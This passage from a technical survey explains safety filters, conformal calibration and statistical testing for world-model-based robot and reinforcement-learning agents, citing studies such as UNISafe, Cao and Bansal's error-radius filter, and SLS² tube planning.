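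UNISafe works only if the networks disagree where the model is wrong. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four simulated control tasks, using the type of recurrent model found in Dreamer. Imagined rollouts from unfamiliar states drifted back towards familiar latent states. Disagreement then fell, although the rollouts were still far from what would really have happened. When the familiar states were highly rewarding, the model also overestimated the return.

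Berger and colleagues still found that disagreement reliably indicates uncertainty about a single step. UNISafe needs only one suspicious transition to trigger, so a sudden jump like the one in the car example can trigger it, but a gradual drift may contain no such transition. The evidence for the drift comes partly from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and Berger and colleagues describe that part as observations rather than definitive findings.

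In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) describe a case in which every network in an ensemble makes the same mistake. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks had learned only the old speed, so their disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. ACoFi, a filter that adjusts its threshold when its value estimates are inconsistent with one another, also failed because its estimates all came from the same wrong model and remained consistent.

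Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. After each step, their filter compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new observation. Recent errors determine a radius $r$ around the next prediction $\hat z$, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius:

$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le r}V(z)$$

When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves almost normally. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose immediately, the radius grew, and the filter steered away in time. A cap on the radius keeps the search from including latent points that don't correspond to any physical situation.

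Cao and Bansal also tested their filter on a real arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, with 480 runs across four filters. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, their filter prevented twice as many failed throws as the best competing filter. UNISafe did well when the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, since that movement was unlike the training data. In a simulated task with altered timing and delayed images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, while Cao and Bansal's filter completed the most attempts safely.

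The new filter has two limitations. It can react only after a prediction has proved wrong, so it can't help when the first mistake is fatal. It also compares latent states, so it can't detect a hazard that the encoder omits, such as the block in the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues.

### Predicting where a model will hallucinate

A designer would rather find these errors before the robot does. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that they come mainly from gaps in the data. They trained a model similar to Dreamer 4 on recordings from 200 simulated tasks and identified three types of hallucination, each with its own consequence for a safety check:

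- In perceptual hallucination, the encoder misrepresents the current scene. For instance, it may place the agent and goal correctly in a new maze but fill in the walls of an old one. Every rollout then starts from the wrong map.
- In action-marginalised hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action. A shield that used such a model would give braking and driving on nearly the same risk.
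- In scene-diverging hallucination, something impossible happens during the rollout, such as a ball in *Pong* teleporting back into play.

Hansen and Wang developed three warning signals that need no labels. The first measures how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second measures how much a prediction shifts while the model is refining it, and the third measures how much predictions vary with the random seed. Across 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the loss of image quality in the rollout.

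The signals can also guide data collection. Hansen and Wang used the first to choose trajectories on ten new tasks, collected 50 per task and trained the model further. Planning with the updated model scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.276 before and 0.362 with expert data. On a real robot, though, this method would deliberately lead the robot into the situations that the model predicts least well, so it would need a simulator or an independent safeguard.

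The same experiment shows why image quality is a poor substitute for a safety test. After the model trained on recordings in which the agent did nothing, it reconstructed the new tasks far more accurately, but its planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.163. The scores come from only three episodes per task, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Averages over a whole image can also hide local errors. *MEND* (2026), which presents a method for correcting a model's predictions while it runs, reports that a small part of the latent state accounts for a disproportionate share of the error. If that part encodes a pedestrian, the model could mispredict the pedestrian and still have a low average error.

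### Keeping the policy close to the data

Instead of detecting bad predictions, a designer can stop the policy from moving quickly into places where the model has no data. In *Deep SPI*, each update may change the probability of an action only by a limited factor:

$$2-C\;\le\;\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\;\le\;C,\qquad 1<C<2$$

With $C=1.2$, an action's probability can change from 10% to between 8% and 12% in one update. An action with a probability of 0.1% needs at least 35 updates to exceed 50%. The agent gathers new experience between updates, so it has time to find out about the forklifts before it relies on the shortcut.

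The limit also means that the probability of any particular $n$-step path can increase by a factor of at most $C^n$, so the same is true of the probability of a violation within $n$ steps. With $C=1.2$, if the old policy has a real 0.1% chance of a collision within 15 steps, the new one has at most a $1.2^{15}\times0.1\%$ chance, or about 1.5%. This bound doesn't depend on the world model, but it is useful only over short horizons, because $1.2^{30}$ is about 237.

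Delgrange and colleagues prove that if updates stay within the limit and the model's losses on the agent's own experience are small, improvement in the model carries over to the real environment, up to a controlled error. The algorithm based on this theory matched or exceeded standard methods on a set of 57 Atari games. However, "safe" here means the expected return doesn't fall, and a policy can increase its return while violating a requirement more often. The algorithm also doesn't use its world model for planning, which Delgrange later identified as a direction for further work.

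### Conformal calibration with nine scores

Conformal calibration turns a score of unknown quality into a decision with a known error rate. Suppose a filter gives each proposed action a danger score between 0 and 1, and the designer wants it to accept at most 20% of hazardous actions. The procedure, as Mootz and colleagues describe it, works as follows:

1. Collect hazardous actions that played no part in training the encoder or the filter, and score them. Suppose there are nine, with scores of 0.31, 0.42, 0.58, 0.66, 0.71, 0.77, 0.83, 0.90 and 0.96.
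2. Calculate $k=\lfloor\delta(n+1)\rfloor$, where $\delta$ is the permitted error rate and $n$ the number of scores. Here $k=0.2\times10=2$.
3. Use the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold, which is 0.42.
4. Refuse every new action that scores 0.42 or more.

The proof relies on symmetry and doesn't require the score to be accurate. If the new hazard comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The filter accepts the new hazard only if its score is one of the two lowest, which has a probability of 2 in 10.

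The guarantee requires at least $1/\delta-1$ hazards, which is 99 for a 1% error rate and 99,999 for 0.001%. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a much worse filter. With a 20% target, the true rate of accepted hazards exceeds 30% for about one in five calibration sets of nine hazards, but for only about 1% of sets of 99.

A calibrated filter can still be useless. With random scores, the same procedure would accept about 20% of hazards but also only about 20% of safe actions, so the robot would hardly move. The guarantee also applies to one hazard at a time, so the risk over an episode grows with the number of hazards the planner proposes.

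The symmetry fails when the new hazards differ from those in the calibration set, and a planner makes this likely. The calibration hazards may come from random driving, while a planner searches for plans that earn a high reward and pass the filter. Cao and Bansal note that the filter's recovery manoeuvres also take the robot into situations that may be missing from the calibration set.

One partial solution is to collect calibration data while the planner and filter are running, and to repeat the calibration whenever either changes. Another is adaptive conformal inference, which Cao and Bansal use to set their radius. It adjusts its working error rate $\alpha_t$ after every step:

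$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the prediction error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With the paper's settings of $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each success raises it by 0.01. The share of misses therefore approaches 20% even if the environment changes.

The share of misses converges slowly to 20%. After $T$ steps, it can differ from 20% by up to $17/T$, which is 17 percentage points after 100 steps. The cap on the radius weakens the result further, and the bound that includes the cap again assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. In the test with the real arm, this bound allows a miss rate of up to 45% plus $17/T$ and holds with 75% probability. These misses are prediction errors, not accidents, and Cao and Bansal state that their method has no formal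 safety guarantee.

### Planning with a calibrated margin of error

A planner can also use calibrated errors while it searches. SLS², presented in *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), first compares the model's one-step predictions with held-out transitions. It uses the errors to calculate a region around each prediction that should contain the real next latent state. The planner then calculates how the errors could build up and how its own corrections would counteract them. This gives a tube around the plan, and the planner accepts the plan only if the whole tube stays clear of predicted failures.

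SLS² calibrates each step to $\delta/T$ to keep the probability of leaving the tube under $\delta$ for a plan of $T$ steps. A 20-step plan with a 5% limit gets 0.25% per step, and calibrating to that level requires at least 399 held-out transitions. With fewer, the error region is infinitely large and no plan is acceptable.

The tube must also stay within the part of the latent space that the calibration data cover, which discourages the planner from exploiting unfamiliar regions. But the theorem holds only if errors during planning resemble those in the calibration set. Nath and colleagues try to meet this condition by collecting calibration data from varied starting points and goals. The theorem covers only errors in the predicted motion, not those of the classifier that recognises failures, which has its own calibrated error rate.

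They tested the planner in simulation with about 35 combinations of start and goal per task. In one task, an arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm. In another, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. Each entry gives the share of runs that were safe and the share that were safe and also reached the goal:

| | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 94%; 94% | 100%; 89% |
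| Same planner, no tube | 31%; 28% | 69%; 61% |
| Same planner, no tube and no limit to familiar states | 25%; 22% | 78%; 69% |
| Latent safety filter | 0%; 0% | 37%; 37% |
| No safety constraint | 0%; 0% | 54%; 54% |

The tube made most of the difference, and staying in familiar states helped little without it. On a third, easier task, SLS² and the latent safety filter were both safe in every run. However, 35 runs without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of up to 8%. Planning took 0.36 seconds per step for the cube and 0.65 for the rope, which is too slow for a robot that makes five decisions a second unless it acts on each plan for several steps. The experiment with real robot arms tested the planner only without safety constraints.

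### Comparing predictions with what happens

Even after calibration, the complete agent still needs to be tested in the environment where it will work. Before the test, the designer should freeze the model, policies and thresholds, and decide on the number of episodes and the conditions. During the test, a program records each predicted risk and what happened next. The designer then groups the predictions, for example into those below 1% and those between 1% and 5%, and checks whether violations occurred about as often as predicted in each group.

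The delivery robot's dry-floor model predicts a violation after 0.25% of warnings, but the true rate is 1%. In 100 warnings, the expected number of violations is 0.25 under the model and one in reality, and a single violation would be weak evidence that the model is wrong. In 1,000 warnings, the expected numbers are 2.5 and 10. If the model were right, ten or more violations would occur in only about three of every 10,000 tests of 1,000 warnings.

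A prediction can be checked only against the outcome of the behaviour it describes. AMBS predicts what the task policy would do without the shield, so a low violation rate with the shield on doesn't confirm the predictions. To check them, the designer has to let the task policy continue without the shield, which is usually acceptable only in a simulator.

Missed dangers and needless refusals need separate counts. If 20 of 1,000 proposed actions are hazardous, a filter that accepts everything is right 98% of the time. Cao and Bansal measured both errors on a real robot arm by replaying recorded throws, using 20 failures and 20 successes in each condition. They counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it left intact. Even if a filter prevented all 20 failures, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%. Replays also can't show whether the robot would have stalled,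 because the recorded commands don't change in response to the filter.

Training with several random seeds tests how reliably the training method produces safe agents, which running more episodes with one trained agent cannot do. If one training run in five produces an unsafe agent, a study with a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and a study with five runs has a 33% chance. It takes 14 runs to bring this below 5%. A designer who will deploy one particular agent still has to test that agent.

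### How much a clean test supports

If the true violation probability is $p$ per episode, the chance of $n$ independent episodes without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n$$

For 300 clean episodes this gives 0.99%, so the test supports the claim that the rate is below about 1%, but not a tighter bound. At five decisions a second, 300 episodes of 1,000 steps take the delivery robot nearly 17 hours. Supporting a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean episodes, or about a week of continuous driving.

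A test can allow some violations if it is longer. To support a claim that the violation rate is below 1%, the designer needs 299 episodes with no violations, 473 with one or 628 with two. A longer test is also less likely to fail a good agent. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.5% usually fails the 299-episode test, but it has about a 79% chance of passing a 2,000-episode test that allows up to 12 violations.

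The designer can't keep retraining and retesting until a version passes. If ten successive versions all have a true violation rate of 1% per episode, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them gets through 300 episodes without a violation. A version that fails needs a fix, and the next test needs a stricter standard to account for the earlier attempts.

The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 2% of the episodes are on a slippery floor, 300 episodes include about six of them, and six episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate as high as 39% on that floor. A designer who suspects that the model is wrong about slippery floors should test them separately. For a deadline rule, the sample size is the number of deadlines the agent faced.

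### A shared benchmark for temporal constraints

Results are hard to compare when every paper defines its own costs and labels. MASA-Safe-RL (Multi and Single Agent Safe Reinforcement Learning), a software library by Goodall, Adalat and colleagues, offers common environments and constraints. It uses the interface of Gymnasium, a standard toolkit for reinforcement learning environments. According to *MASA Safe RL Docs*, the library covers constrained Markov decision processes, limits on probability, reach-avoid tasks (reaching a goal without entering a forbidden area) and LTL safety properties expressed as automata. The designer supplies a labelling function and a cost function. The algorithms listed on MASA-Safe-RL's *Constraints* page include a Lagrangian method, constrained policy optimisation and shielded agents. Users can set the random seed from the command line.

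Goodall and Belardinelli used the library for RECREG's nine small tasks. One of the grid worlds comes with three requirements, so a designer can change the requirement while keeping the environment the same. These environments have few enough states that exact model checking can compute a policy's true violation probability, which the designer can then compare with a learned model's estimate.

According to its documentation, the library is at a very early stage. The nine tasks also have states that fit in a table, so they can't show whether a camera-based model keeps a hazard in its latent state or makes a car jump out of a region it has never seen.
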